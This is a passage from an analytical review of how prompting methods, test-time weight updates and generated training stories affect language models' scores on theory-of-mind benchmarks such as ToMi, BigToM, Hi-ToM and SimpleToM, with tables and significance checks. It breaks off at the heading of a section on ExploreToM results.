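The simplest tests leave almost no room for improvement. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each container, and GPT-5 gave the right one close to 100% at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On BigToM, all 14 models and settings in Kim and colleagues' 2025 results scored between 93% and 99%. When a model already scores 98%, a prompt can add at most 2 points. The exact paired test needs at least six corrected errors for significance, so at 98% accuracy, even a prompt that fixed every error and caused no new ones would need about 300 questions to reach it.

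You and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026, on Hi-ToM and on their own harder benchmark, HopToM:

| Model | Hi-ToM, step by step | HopToM, question alone | HopToM, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 80.3% | 56.2% | 58.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 36.5% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 36.2% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.5% | 34.0% | 43.2% |

Hi-ToM's conflicting answer keys make a perfect score nearly impossible, so the two best models probably have less room to improve than their 20-point gap to 100% suggests. A model that answers both copies of a question the same way can get only one of each conflicting pair right, which limits it to 88.5% if both copies count. Two more elaborate prompting methods, TimeToM and RecToM, left GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 within 2 points of their step-by-step scores.

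A high Hi-ToM score is also weak evidence that a model can track deeply nested beliefs. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch a cake being moved, and know that the others saw it too, that one event is enough to work out where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. You et al. found that only 2.5% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions depend on four different events. HopToM's main questions all require a separate event for each level of belief. They are hard for people too. In a small pilot, participants who could not reread the stories answered a third of the questions correctly.

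HopToM therefore leaves plenty of room for improvement, but comparing its two columns doesn't isolate the effect of the step-by-step instruction. The scores for the question alone cover 1,000 questions about stories and dialogues, while the step-by-step scores cover only the 500 about stories. The apparent gain is about 2 points for GPT-6 Sol and 23 for Claude Opus 5.5. On fourth-order questions, the four models averaged 39.3% with the instruction and 60.5% with their built-in thinking switched on instead. HopTrace, in which the model only records who saw what and a program works out the nested beliefs, raised the average with thinking to 83.2%. The 500 story questions are much less informative than 500 independent ones, because all the stories are variations on ten basic plots.

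## Perspective-taking in two prompts: SimToM

When a model reasons step by step, its prompt still contains the whole story, including events that a character missed. SimToM, introduced in *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023), uses two prompts to remove those events before the model answers. The first contains the story and an instruction to list the events that a particular character knows about. The second contains only the listed events, followed by the question.

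The SimToM paper gives an example about a latte. A woman fills a cup with steamed whole milk. While she isn't looking, a man replaces it with oat milk. She then adds cinnamon, which he doesn't see, and both watch the customer receive the drink. The model is asked which latte the woman thinks the customer got. The right answer is whole milk with cinnamon, but with step-by-step prompting, models often name the real drink, oat milk with cinnamon. With SimToM, the first reply should list only that the woman filled the cup with whole milk, added cinnamon and served the drink. The second prompt then doesn't mention oat milk, so the model only has to read the answer from the remaining events. For a question about the man, the first step would have to remove the cinnamon instead.

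With an ordinary prompt, the model answers question *q* about story *s* according to *p*(answer | *s*, *q*; θ). SimToM first has the model write a shorter story *s′*, containing what the character knows, and then uses

*p*(answer | *s′*, *q*; θ).

The idea comes from simulation theory, which Alvin Goldman and other philosophers developed. In this theory, people understand each other by imagining that they have the other person's beliefs and desires, then working out what they themselves would think or do. In its main rival, theory-theory, people apply general rules, such as that someone with normal sight will see what is in front of them. Wilf and colleagues don't take a side, and their ToMi prompts draw on both theories. After the filtered story, the second prompt adds "You are" and the character's name, in line with simulation theory. The first prompt, however, lists rules for what characters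 know. They know what they do themselves and what happens in the room they are in, but not what happens there after they leave.

### Results on false-belief questions

Wilf and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two small open models from Meta, Llama-2-7b and Llama-2-13b. They used 1,000 questions from ToMi (100 of each of ten types) and 800 from BigToM (200 of each of four types). Each sample included 400 false-belief questions with two answer options. Unlike Gandhi and colleagues, they scored true-belief and false-belief questions separately, so guessing gives 50%. Refusals counted as wrong, and the Llama models often refused, so they could score below 50% without favouring the wrong option.

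The table shows false-belief accuracy in percent. The gain is the improvement over whichever of the other two prompts did better, and its standard error comes from the formula for two independent samples.

| Test and model | Plain prompt | Step by step | SimToM | Gain over the better prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM, Llama-2-7b | 47.5 | 31.5 | 70.5 | +23.0 | 3.4 |
| BigToM, Llama-2-13b | 41.25 | 52.25 | 61.75 | +9.5 | 3.5 |
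| BigToM, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 41.0 | 56.25 | 70.5 | +14.25 | 3.4 |
| BigToM, GPT-4 | 89.0 | 93.25 | 92.0 | −1.25 | 1.8 |
| ToMi, Llama-2-7b | 28.25 | 24.0 | 40.0 | +11.75 | 3.3 |
| ToMi, Llama-2-13b | 39.25 | 16.5 | 35.5 | −3.75 | 3.4 |
| ToMi, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.25 | 34.0 | 81.0 | +13.75 | 3.1 |
| ToMi, GPT-4 | 25.5 | 74.25 | 87.75 | +13.5 | 2.7 |

The size of SimToM's gain depends heavily on the baseline. SimToM raises GPT-4's ToMi score by 62 points over the plain prompt but by only 13.5 over step-by-step prompting. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 got just 2% of the first-order false-belief questions right. Guessing would have got about half of them right, so GPT-4 was almost always choosing the wrong container, presumably the one that really held the object. Any method that corrected this error would have produced a huge gain. Step-by-step prompting halved GPT-3.5-Turbo's ToMi score, so SimToM's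 gain for that model is larger over step-by-step prompting (47 points) than over the plain prompt (about 14).

Plain-prompt scores also vary between papers. *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (Zhou, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) measured 93% for GPT-4 with a plain prompt on ToMi, which is higher than GPT-4's score with SimToM in the table. That paper used different stories, different wording and probably a different version of the model. A 62-point gain over a baseline that varies this much is weak evidence of how well SimToM would do elsewhere.

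### Which gains are larger than chance

Wilf and colleagues report no significance tests, but they used enough questions to settle most of the comparisons. Six of the eight differences in the table are gains of at least 2.7 standard errors, and all six remain significant after Holm's correction. The formula for separate samples is conservative here because they tested every prompt on the same questions.

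GPT-4's loss of 1.25 points on BigToM, a net loss of five questions out of 400, is not statistically significant. Even if only those five answers had changed, the exact paired test would give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, and any further changes would raise it. GPT-4's 3-point gain over the plain prompt has an unpaired p-value of 0.15. It would be significant in a paired test if fewer than 38 answers changed, but the paper does not report how many did. GPT-4 had little room to improve on BigToM, and it had also helped write the benchmark. Llama-2-13b's fall of 3.75 points on ToMi could also be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of 3.

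Some of these results are less certain because questions share a story. BigToM's 400 false-belief questions come in pairs from 200 stories, which could multiply the standard errors by up to √2. With an increase that large, Llama-2-13b's 9.5-point gain would just miss significance, while the other two BigToM gains would remain clearly significant. ToMi's stories come from a limited set of templates, which could also increase the standard errors. The three ToMi gains would remain significant if the standard errors were 1.8 times as large, but not if they were three times as large, as Miller found on one reading test.

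### What happened on the other questions

Some of the gains on false-belief questions came with losses on true-belief questions. On BigToM, Llama-2-7b gained 23 points on false-belief questions but fell from 59.75% to 44% on true-belief ones. Its overall gain of 3.6 points on 800 questions is not significant (p = 0.14). The model may have cut the unexpected event from most stories, whether or not the character had noticed it. That would raise its false-belief score even if it understood no better what the character knew.

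Llama-2-13b shows the opposite pattern on ToMi. Its false-belief score didn't improve, but its overall accuracy rose by 10 points because it did better on true-belief questions and on questions about where the object was. The best evidence for SimToM comes from GPT-4. With SimToM, its overall accuracy on ToMi was 87.8%, compared with 74.4% with step-by-step prompting and 66.5% with the plain prompt. Both gains are far larger than chance would explain.

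Even for GPT-4, SimToM's advantage over step-by-step prompting on false-belief questions came entirely from first-order questions, where accuracy rose from 63% to 95%. On second-order questions, accuracy was 80.5% with SimToM and 85.5% with step-by-step prompting, a difference that could be due to chance. The method's design may explain the lack of improvement. For "Where does Anne think Sally will look?", SimToM filters the story down to what Anne knows, so the model still has to work out what Anne thinks Sally knows.

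### What the ablations rule out

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to find out whether that part matters. Wilf and colleagues ran theirs on GPT-3.5-Turbo, with these results on false-belief questions:

| Version | ToMi | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| SimToM | 81.0% | 70.5% |
| Both steps in one prompt | 58.75% | 50.75% |
| Two prompts, with general reasoning first | 31.75% | 37.25% |
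| Plain prompt plus SimToM's rules | 71.5% | not tested |
| Step by step plus SimToM's rules | 78.75% | not tested |
| SimToM with three examples of filtering | 85.5% | 90.5% |
| Perspectives written by people | 96% | 96% |

In the one-prompt version, the model lists what the character knows and then answers, with the full story still in view. Its low scores show that the instruction to take a perspective is not enough by itself. But the single prompt seems to have confused the model more generally. On BigToM's true-belief questions, which require no filtering, accuracy fell from 92.75% with SimToM to 58.75% with the single prompt.

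In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner comparison. They gave models a correct list of who perceived each sentence of a ToMi story. When given the full story as well, GPT-4 Turbo answered 72.3% of the false-belief questions correctly. When a program removed the sentences that the character had not perceived, its score rose to 99.3%, and Llama-3-70B's rose from 32% to 98%. The models had the information they needed in both conditions, so the improvement came from hiding the rest of the story.

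The general-reasoning version also uses two prompts, but the first asks the model to reason step by step instead of taking a character's perspective. It did worse than the plain prompt on both benchmarks, so SimToM's gain does not come just from querying the model twice. More reasoning does not explain the gain either, since sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer gave 33.5% on ToMi, about the same as a single chain.

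In the rows with added rules, Wilf and colleagues added the rules about who knows what to the ordinary prompts. This raised the step-by-step score on false-belief questions from 34% to 78.75%, and SimToM's remaining lead of 2.25 points is not significant (p = 0.43). For GPT-3.5-Turbo on ToMi, rules therefore explain most of SimToM's 47-point gain over step-by-step prompting on these questions. Wilf and colleagues concluded that adding the rules made no difference, which is roughly true of overall accuracy but not of false-belief questions. SimToM still had a significant lead of 6.2 points over all 1,000 questions, but about two thirds of it came from questions about where the object was, which do not test theory of mind.

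Adding solved examples of filtering raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on BigToM by 20 points, so the model's weakness there was in filtering the story, not in answering from a filtered one. The examples may not account for the whole gain, because the new BigToM prompt also broke the filtering into three explicit steps. The 4.5-point gain on ToMi is not significant by an unpaired test (p = 0.09).

For the last row, four paid annotators wrote the characters' perspectives by cutting sentences from the stories, without seeing the questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo then scored 96% on both sets of false-belief questions, so its errors don't come mainly from an inability to answer from a well-filtered story. However, this doesn't show that the model has theory of mind, because the annotators had already worked out what each character knows. Once the sentence in which Anne moves the marble is removed, the basket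 is the only location left in the story, and the model can find it by ordinary reading.

Even with perfect filtering, using human-written perspectives, overall accuracy on ToMi was only 82%. If the model still got all the questions about the object's location right, it got only about 59% of the true-belief questions right.

### When no narrator knows everything

SimToM deletes the events a character missed, so it needs a story whose narrator reports everything. Real situations often require inferring what someone thinks from incomplete information. Wilf and colleagues explored this with 30 hand-picked questions from CosmosQA, a set of questions about everyday texts such as blog posts. In one post, the writer wonders why a romantic interest has not replied to a message. Asked for that person's perspective, GPT-3.5-Turbo suggested that they might have been busy with schoolwork, which was the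 key to the right answer. In other cases the model added details that the text did not support, and once it based a detailed perspective on a premise that was not in the text. Wilf and colleagues do not report accuracy on these questions, so it is unclear how often the method fails on them.

*Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (2025) points out that filtering applies only to stories in which the state of the world changes. It tests a simpler method that leaves the story intact and starts the model's answer with a sentence about putting oneself in the character's shoes. *PICTURE* (2026) argues against hiding events and instead has the model state what each character does not know. This matters for a question such as whether Mary knows that her chips are mouldy, because if SimToM's first prompt has removed the mould, the second no longer contains the fact she is unaware of. In *PICTURE*'s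 experiments, adding step-by-step reasoning to SimToM gave no consistent gain, whereas stating the missing knowledge did significantly better.

SimToM's prompts also depend on the format of the benchmarks. The program finds the character's name by its position, as the third word of a ToMi question or the first word of a BigToM story. The BigToM prompt even says that the story contains an unexpected event and that its last sentence may reveal whether the character noticed. Jung and colleagues criticize this tailoring, and their rerun of SimToM on newer models gave mixed results on ToMi's false-belief questions:

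| Model | Plain prompt | Step by step | SimToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.0% | 93.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 98.7% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.3% | 90.0% | 77.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 59.7% | 63.0% | 66.0% |

GPT-4o's 45-point drop is far too large to be due to chance. The cause is unclear, but SimToM evidently does not reliably help a stronger model, even on a benchmark its prompts were written for. Step-by-step prompting did better on three of the four models. *UniToMBench* (2025) also found that SimToM's effect varied between models. OpenAI's models improved most consistently, but some models using SimToM occasionally answered as if all the characters knew the same things.

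### Other ways to separate what characters know

*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), published a few months before SimToM, introduced SymbolicToM, which keeps a separate graph for what Bob believes, what Bob thinks Alice believes, and so on. Each new event changes only the graphs of characters who witnessed it. The program then picks the right graph and shortens "Where will Bob think that Alice will look for the celery?" to "Where is the celery?". This raised the average accuracy of GPT-3 Davinci on ToMi from 54% to 92%, far more than chance would explain on 600 questions. But the gain is only weak evidence of the model's own abilities, because when Jung and colleagues ran SymbolicToM with five different models, all five had the same false-belief accuracy, 97.7%.

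In PercepToM, Jung and colleagues' own method, the model labels who perceived each sentence, and a simple program then deletes the sentences that the character missed. With this method, GPT-4 Turbo's false-belief accuracy on ToMi rose from 78% to 100%, which is clearly significant. GPT-4o's rose by only 1.1 points, which could easily be due to chance, and step-by-step prompting worked better for that model.

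*TimeToM* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) numbers the events in a story and has the model list the times at which each character was present. Suppose John is there from time 1 to time 7 and Bob from time 1 to time 5. To answer where John thinks Bob will look, the method keeps only the events from times 1 to 5, when both were present, and has the model answer where Bob would look given those events. This turns a second-order question into a first-order one. GPT-4 reached 98.75% on ToMi's false-belief questions, 11 points above SimToM on the same test set, and this difference is again clearly larger than chance would explain. Chen and colleagues point out that all of these methods work in stages without correcting earlier ones, so a mistake about who saw what carries through to the answer.

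Foresee and Reflect, from Zhou and colleagues, addresses a different difficulty, knowing what to infer when nobody asks about beliefs. They rewrote about 500 ToMi stories so that two characters plan to use an object soon, and the model must choose which one to give information to. The correct choice is the character who didn't see the object being moved. The prompt has the model predict what each character will do and what problems might arise, then consider which action would help. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, a gain of about seven standard errors, while step-by-step prompting helped little. When the researchers inserted irrelevant predictions into the reasoning, accuracy fell to 42%, below the score with no special prompt.

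## Reminders, examples and weight updates compared on the same questions

Foresee and Reflect helped GPT-4 decide what to infer when the questions didn't mention beliefs. SimpleToM, the test with Mary's mouldy chips, shows how often models fail at this. Gu and colleagues tested 21 models on 1,147 stories. GPT-5 answered 98.5% of the awareness questions correctly but only 64.4% of the behaviour questions, a difference of 34.1 points. The 95% interval for this difference is 31 to 37 points, based on a paired bootstrap, which recomputes the difference on thousands of random resamples of the stories.

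The researchers then tried to close the gap with prompts. The simplest was a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to consider everyone's mental state. For the reminder, they first asked the model the awareness question, then placed that question and the model's answer above the behaviour or judgment question. The awareness hint combined step-by-step prompting with an instruction to think carefully about what each person is aware of. The table shows accuracy in percent.

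| Question and model | Plain prompt | System prompt | Step by step | Reminder | Step by step with hint | Hint and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, GPT-4o | 49.5 | 47.3 | 62.8 | 82.8 | 87.4 | 93.5 |
| Behaviour, Llama-3.1-405B | 58.2 | 64.5 | 57.2 | 89.5 | 87.5 | 94.9 |
| Behaviour, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0 | 68.9 | 77.2 | 96.9 | 92.7 | 96.9 |
| Judgment, GPT-4o | 15.3 | 14.9 | 39.2 | 42.2 | 86.7 | 94.7 |
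| Judgment, Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 9.9 | 35.2 | 25.8 | 79.9 | 90.7 |
| Judgment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.1 | 39.4 | 84.1 | 77.8 | 96.5 |

With 1,147 questions, two scores near 50% must differ by about 4 percentage points to be significantly different in an unpaired test. The gains from the reminder are all far larger than that. The system prompt made a significant difference only to Llama's behaviour predictions.

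One story shows why general reasoning helps less than the hint. Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her. When asked to think step by step, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would worry about safety and call animal control. With the hint, it noted that the neighbour doesn't know about the snake and would offer to help carry the toolbox.

The reminder is wrong whenever the model's first answer is wrong. GPT-3.5 got just 36.5% of the awareness questions right, so most of its reminders were wrong, and its behaviour score rose only from 7.6% to 12.2%.

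Every SimpleToM story is about someone who lacks the key information, so a model that always answered "not aware", chose the uninformed action and called it reasonable would score 100% without considering what anyone knows. BigToM includes matched true-belief stories, on which this kind of shortcut fails, but SimpleToM has none. A prompt could therefore raise a model's SimpleToM score to 100% just by making it assume ignorance.

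### The same answers in the prompt or in the weights

Saxena and colleagues compared reminders, solved examples and a form of training on three open models that are small by current standards: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-oss-20B. For comparison, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a LessWrong post, reports that GPT-5.5 gets 67.4% on FANToM's all-correct score, up from 12.3% for GPT-4 in 2023. People get 87.5%.

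Besides SimpleToM, Hi-ToM and OpenToM, the comparison included DynToM, a 2025 benchmark by Yang Xiao and colleagues in which mental states change over five scenes. In one example, a hotel employee suspects some guests, learns that they are on a scavenger hunt, and later investigates thefts by staff. The hardest questions ask how his beliefs change over the whole story. With seven or eight options per question, random guessing gets about 14% of answers right.

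For each test question, Saxena and colleagues selected one to four answered questions from the same group. For SimpleToM, they used one behaviour question from the same type of scenario, such as groceries with a hidden defect. For Hi-ToM and OpenToM, they used questions about the same story. They either placed the answered questions in the prompt as in-context examples or used them for test-time training, which briefly updates some of the model's weights.

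The updates work through LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to each selected weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it has few adjustable numbers. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 of them, compared with 16.8 million in the original. Saxena and colleagues added such corrections, together called Δθ, to the top quarter of the model's layers. With *m* answered questions *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ, training reduces

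*L* = −(1/*m*) Σⱼ log [*p*(correct answerⱼ | *x*ⱼ; θ + Δθ) / Σ꜀ *p*(option *c* | *x*ⱼ; θ + Δθ)].

This raises the probability of each correct answer relative to the other options. After three small training steps, the model answers the test question. The corrections then return to their starting values, so nothing carries over to the next question. The cycle takes about 0.4 seconds for the two smaller models.

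As a control, the same corrections were trained to predict the words of the stories, without any answers. On Hi-ToM, training on answers raised Llama's accuracy from 41.4% to 54.4% and GPT-oss's from 32.6% to 47.3%. Training on the stories alone left Llama at 41.4% and GPT-oss at 31.6%. The gains therefore came from the answers, not from extra exposure to the text.

Saxena and colleagues tested only one version of test-time training, probably not the best, and didn't combine weight updates with examples in the prompt. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) did combine them in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, which raised accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 50.5% to 57.8%. They trained on small practice prompts, in which the model answered one example after seeing the others. When they trained on each question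 and answer separately, as Saxena and colleagues did, the model solved 38% fewer puzzles on another benchmark.

### Which gains on SimpleToM are larger than chance

The table shows accuracy on behaviour and judgment questions, averaged over three seeds. Saxena and colleagues report 95% bootstrap intervals for all these scores, most of which extend 2 to 3 points either side of the score.

| Method | Llama: behaviour | Llama: judgment | Qwen: behaviour | Qwen: judgment | GPT-oss: behaviour | GPT-oss: judgment |
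|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 28.9 | 26.2 | 50.7 | 74.0 | 69.6 | 3.1 |
| Reminder | 63.2 | 34.0 | 62.0 | 85.4 | 74.8 | 17.6 |
| One answered example | 66.0 | 14.0 | 60.5 | 45.4 | 73.4 | 26.8 |
| Weight updates | 37.1 | 26.4 | 55.0 | 74.5 | 71.4 | 5.3 |
| Reminder and weight updates | 69.7 | 33.7 | 66.4 | 86.4 | 77.3 | 18.7 |

With the plain prompt, Llama scored 99.4% on awareness, 70.5 points higher than on behaviour. The reminder alone raised its behaviour score by 34.3 points, and adding weight updates raised it by another 6.5, for a total of 40.8. The additional 6.5-point gain is statistically significant (unpaired p ≈ 0.001), and the intervals for the two conditions don't overlap.

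For the other two models, the case for adding weight updates to the reminder is weaker. GPT-oss gained another 2.5 points on behaviour questions, which could be due to chance (p = 0.16). Qwen gained 4.4 points (p = 0.03), but the stories are not independent. The 1,147 stories involve only 319 different objects or actions, because the story-writing models produced several versions of each, such as one with mouldy chips and another with a dead cockroach. Even a moderate correlation between versions would make Qwen's gain statistically insignificant. On judgment questions, adding weight updates to the reminder changed no model's score by more than about 1 point, which could also be due to chance.

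Adding weight updates to the reminder raised Qwen's overall score by 5.5 points, the largest such increase. About two thirds of the increase came from awareness questions, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 94.7%. This is odd because Saxena and colleagues describe the combined method as using the reminder only on behaviour and judgment questions, so on awareness questions it should match weight updates alone, which scored 83.0%. Different training settings might explain the difference, but they don't discuss it.

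A single answered example improved some abilities and worsened others. It more than doubled Llama's behaviour score but nearly halved its judgment score, from 26.2% to 14.0%, and both changes are much larger than random variation would explain. Qwen gained about 10 points on behaviour and lost almost 29 on judgment. GPT-oss gained 24 points on judgment, but its score of 26.8% was still far below chance. The example was always a behaviour question, which may be why behaviour scores improved most consistently. Llama's average over all three question types rose from 51.5% to 59.8%, so reporting only the average would have hidden its loss on judgment.

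The reminder had opposite effects on Llama-3.1-8B in the two papers. Gu and colleagues found that it lowered judgment accuracy from 54.6% to 27.2%, while Saxena and colleagues found that it raised accuracy from 26.2% to 34.0%. Both changes are much larger than chance would explain. Qwen's plain-prompt judgment score was 23.4% in the first paper and 74.0% in the second, a larger difference than any method in the table produced. The most likely cause is the scoring method. Gu and colleagues had the model write "(A)" or "(B)", whereas Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to the text of each option. Bootstrap intervals don't include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of scoring method.

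### Examples about the same story

On the other benchmarks, examples in the prompt often did much better than weight updates. On OpenToM, Llama reached 56.4% with examples, 43.1% with weight updates and 42.5% with the plain prompt. But the examples included correct answers about the same story, which Saxena and colleagues acknowledge may reveal facts relevant to the test question. In one OpenToM story, Diego moves a scarf from a basket to a donation bin while Amir watches. If an example states that Amir thinks the basket is now less full, the model can infer that Amir knows about the move. On Hi-ToM, four answered examples can cover all of a story's other questions.

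Saxena and colleagues therefore also tested examples from other stories:

| Test and model | Plain prompt | Examples, same story | Examples, other stories | Weight updates, same story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM, Llama | 41.4 | 60.3 | 42.5 | 54.4 |
| Hi-ToM, Qwen | 40.7 | 60.6 | 48.2 | 40.7 |
| Hi-ToM, GPT-oss | 32.6 | 39.5 | 29.3 | 47.3 |
| OpenToM, Llama | 42.5 | 56.4 | 48.5 | 43.1 |
| OpenToM, Qwen | 40.5 | 60.4 | 42.3 | 40.5 |
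| OpenToM, GPT-oss | 35.6 | 28.9 | 27.8 | 36.0 |
| DynToM, Llama | 19.7 | 32.6 | 30.4 | 20.7 |
| DynToM, Qwen | 35.7 | 39.9 | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| DynToM, GPT-oss | 13.0 | 13.3 | 13.6 | 13.2 |

When the examples come from other stories, Llama's gain on Hi-ToM shrinks from 19 points to 1, and Qwen's gain on OpenToM shrinks from 20 points to 2. Both remaining gains are within noise, so most of the improvement on these two tests depended on information about the story in question. Some of it did not, since Qwen still gains 7.5 points on Hi-ToM and Llama 6 points on OpenToM, both significant by an unpaired test. On DynToM, examples from other stories worked almost as well as examples from the same story.

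The same doubt applies to the large gains from weight updates on Hi-ToM. The model was trained on answers about the same story it was tested on, and no version was trained on other stories.

Hi-ToM's duplicate questions may also have leaked answers. Saxena and colleagues used 1,200 questions, which matches the benchmark's two copies of 600. If they chose examples from both copies together, a test question's duplicate could have appeared among the examples with its answer, which would usually be the same as the test question's. They excluded the test question itself from the examples but don't mention its duplicate.

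GPT-oss scored 36.0% on OpenToM with weight updates and 28.9% with examples, and Saxena and colleagues conclude that it does better with weight updates. The intervals suggest that this gap comes from examples lowering the score (27.0–30.9%, against 33.6–37.8% with the plain prompt). Weight updates did not clearly change it (34.0–38.2%).

The interval printed for GPT-oss's Hi-ToM score with weight updates is doubtful. The score is 47.3% and the printed interval is 46.3% to 48.3%, but the usual formula for 1,200 questions gives about 44.5% to 50.1%. The 14.7-point gain is significant with either interval. The paper gives no intervals for Llama and Qwen on these two tests, and does not report how much scores varied between seeds.

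Weight updates sometimes work better than a prompt containing the same text. Outside theory of mind, *No Time Like the Present* (2026) tested an AI agent on household tasks in a text-based game. The agent's success rate was 51.4% without help, 49.3% with a summary in the prompt, and 54.3% when the same summary was used for weight updates. The paper's explanation is that the summary in the prompt competes for attention with the agent's growing record of past actions. Short stories with a few examples cause much less of this competition.

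### SimToM and SymbolicToM retested

Saxena and colleagues also ran versions of the two earlier methods for separating what characters know. The table shows the change from the plain prompt in percentage points.

| Model | SimToM on Hi-ToM | SymbolicToM on Hi-ToM | SimToM on OpenToM | SymbolicToM on OpenToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.4 | +6.1 | +5.6 | +6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | +2.3 | +5.1 | +2.2 |
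| GPT-oss-20B | −0.9 | −6.9 | −1.2 | −6.7 |

In an unpaired test, changes of less than about 4 points on Hi-ToM and 3 on OpenToM are not statistically significant. SimToM therefore had no detectable effect on Hi-ToM but helped two of the three models on OpenToM. SymbolicToM helped Llama on both benchmarks and harmed GPT-oss on both. Correlations between questions about the same story would raise these thresholds, and Llama's 6.1-point gain on Hi-ToM could then no longer be significant.

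These results are weak evidence about the original methods. Jung and colleagues had found that hiding the events a character missed was what mattered, but Saxena and colleagues' second SimToM prompt includes the full story as well as the model's notes about each character. They limited the notes to 192 tokens, which may be too few for Hi-ToM's long stories. Their version of SymbolicToM uses two prompts and has the model track beliefs itself, whereas Sclar and colleagues used a program to do this.

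The step-by-step condition has a similar problem. The prompt told the models to think step by step, but the researchers scored the answer options directly, apparently without letting the models write any steps. This particularly disadvantages GPT-oss, because OpenAI trained it to reason before answering.

### Does recovery reveal hidden competence?

Saxena and colleagues argue that many failures with a plain prompt are recoverable, so standard tests understate what models can do. This follows from the reminder results. It would be a stronger claim to say that the models already had the necessary social reasoning and only failed to apply it.

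The reminder is the best evidence for this stronger conclusion because the model generates its content. Llama answers that Mary is unaware of the mould, and with that answer in its context, it usually predicts that she will pay. But the researchers still help by choosing the question, whereas in a conversation nobody tells the model that Mary's knowledge of the chips matters.

The reminder could also work by a shortcut, if the word "No" after a question about mould makes the option that mentions mould less likely. Stories in which Mary sees the mould would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the reminder then moved the model towards "report the mould", the model would be using the mental state to predict behaviour.

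*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could predict actions from mental states and infer mental states from actions. In both of its experimental settings, the two kinds of answer were less consistent than a coherent theory of mind would require. The paper concludes that they are unrelated, but imperfect agreement can't support so strong a claim. Still, if the model answers the two kinds of question by partly separate means, a correct answer about awareness is weak evidence that it could also predict behaviour.

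Failure after help is just as hard to interpret. On DynToM, Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table of the correct beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions for each scene. Llama's accuracy rose only from 19.7% to 22.0%, and Qwen's from 35.7% to 42.2%. Llama did better, at 30.4%, when given four answered examples from other stories, which contained no facts about the story in question. The examples may have clarified the task or hinted at what correct answers look like. Llama's low score with the table therefore doesn't by itself show that it cannot reason about how mental states change.

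## Supervised fine-tuning on generated stories: ExploreToM

The weight updates in Saxena and colleagues' experiments lasted for only one question. Supervised fine-tuning makes such changes permanent, so the model needs no special prompt afterwards. Suitable training data is hard to find because ordinary text rarely spells out who believes what, and most theory-of-mind tests are small or repetitive. Melanie Sclar, who also led the work on SymbolicToM, reported in 2023 that models fine-tuned on such tests learned the structure of the stories instead of the reasoning. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (2024), by Sclar, Yu and colleagues, introduced ExploreToM, a program that generates more varied stories.

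### How ExploreToM builds a story

A language model first invents a setting, with characters, rooms, an object, opaque containers and topics of conversation. The plot consists of actions from a fixed list. Characters can enter or leave a room, move the object, change its state (for example by salting an apple), tell others about a change, or chat about a topic. A character can also secretly watch an action, or be too distracted to notice it.

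Each action is a function that updates a record with three parts:

(*w*, *b*₁, *b*₂) → (*w*′, *b*₁′, *b*₂′).

Here *w* is the real state of the world, *b*₁ is what each character believes about it, and *b*₂ is what each character thinks each of the others believes. When Beth leaves the kitchen, *w* changes. *b*₁ changes only for the characters who were in the kitchen, and *b*₂ only for pairs of characters who were both there. Ordinary code makes these updates, so the program can work out the correct answers without a language model.

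In one of the paper's stories, David and Sarah enter a study. Sarah puts a prototype in a metal filing cabinet, and David leaves. Mark then comes in and moves the prototype to a wooden chest. The program keeps track as follows:

| Event | Real location | David's belief | Sarah's belief | What Sarah thinks David believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah moves the prototype | cabinet | cabinet | cabinet | cabinet |
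| David leaves | cabinet | cabinet | cabinet | cabinet |
| Mark moves the prototype | chest | cabinet | chest | cabinet |

David therefore has a false belief and will search the cabinet, while Sarah, who never left the room, will search the chest. GPT-4o answered "cabinet" for both, so it was wrong about Sarah.

The program also searches for plots that a chosen model gets wrong. It adds three actions at a time and prefers partial plots *s* with a low value of

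*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*).

*g*(*s*) is the model's accuracy on questions about the plot so far. *h*(*s*) is a small penalty that grows as fewer random continuations meet the user's conditions, such as a certain number of characters. This is a version of A\* search, a standard method for finding the shortest path to a goal. On the hardest combinations of actions, accuracy was 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. But the search made only a small difference, since Llama's accuracy was just 2 points higher when Sclar and colleagues generated plots without it and kept the hardest.

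Finally, a language model turns each action into a sentence or two of prose, which introduces some errors. A human checker agreed with the program's answers to 99 of 100 questions about bare plots but only 89 of 100 about the prose versions, so roughly a tenth of the answers about prose stories may be wrong or debatable.

### The largest gains came on the most similar tests

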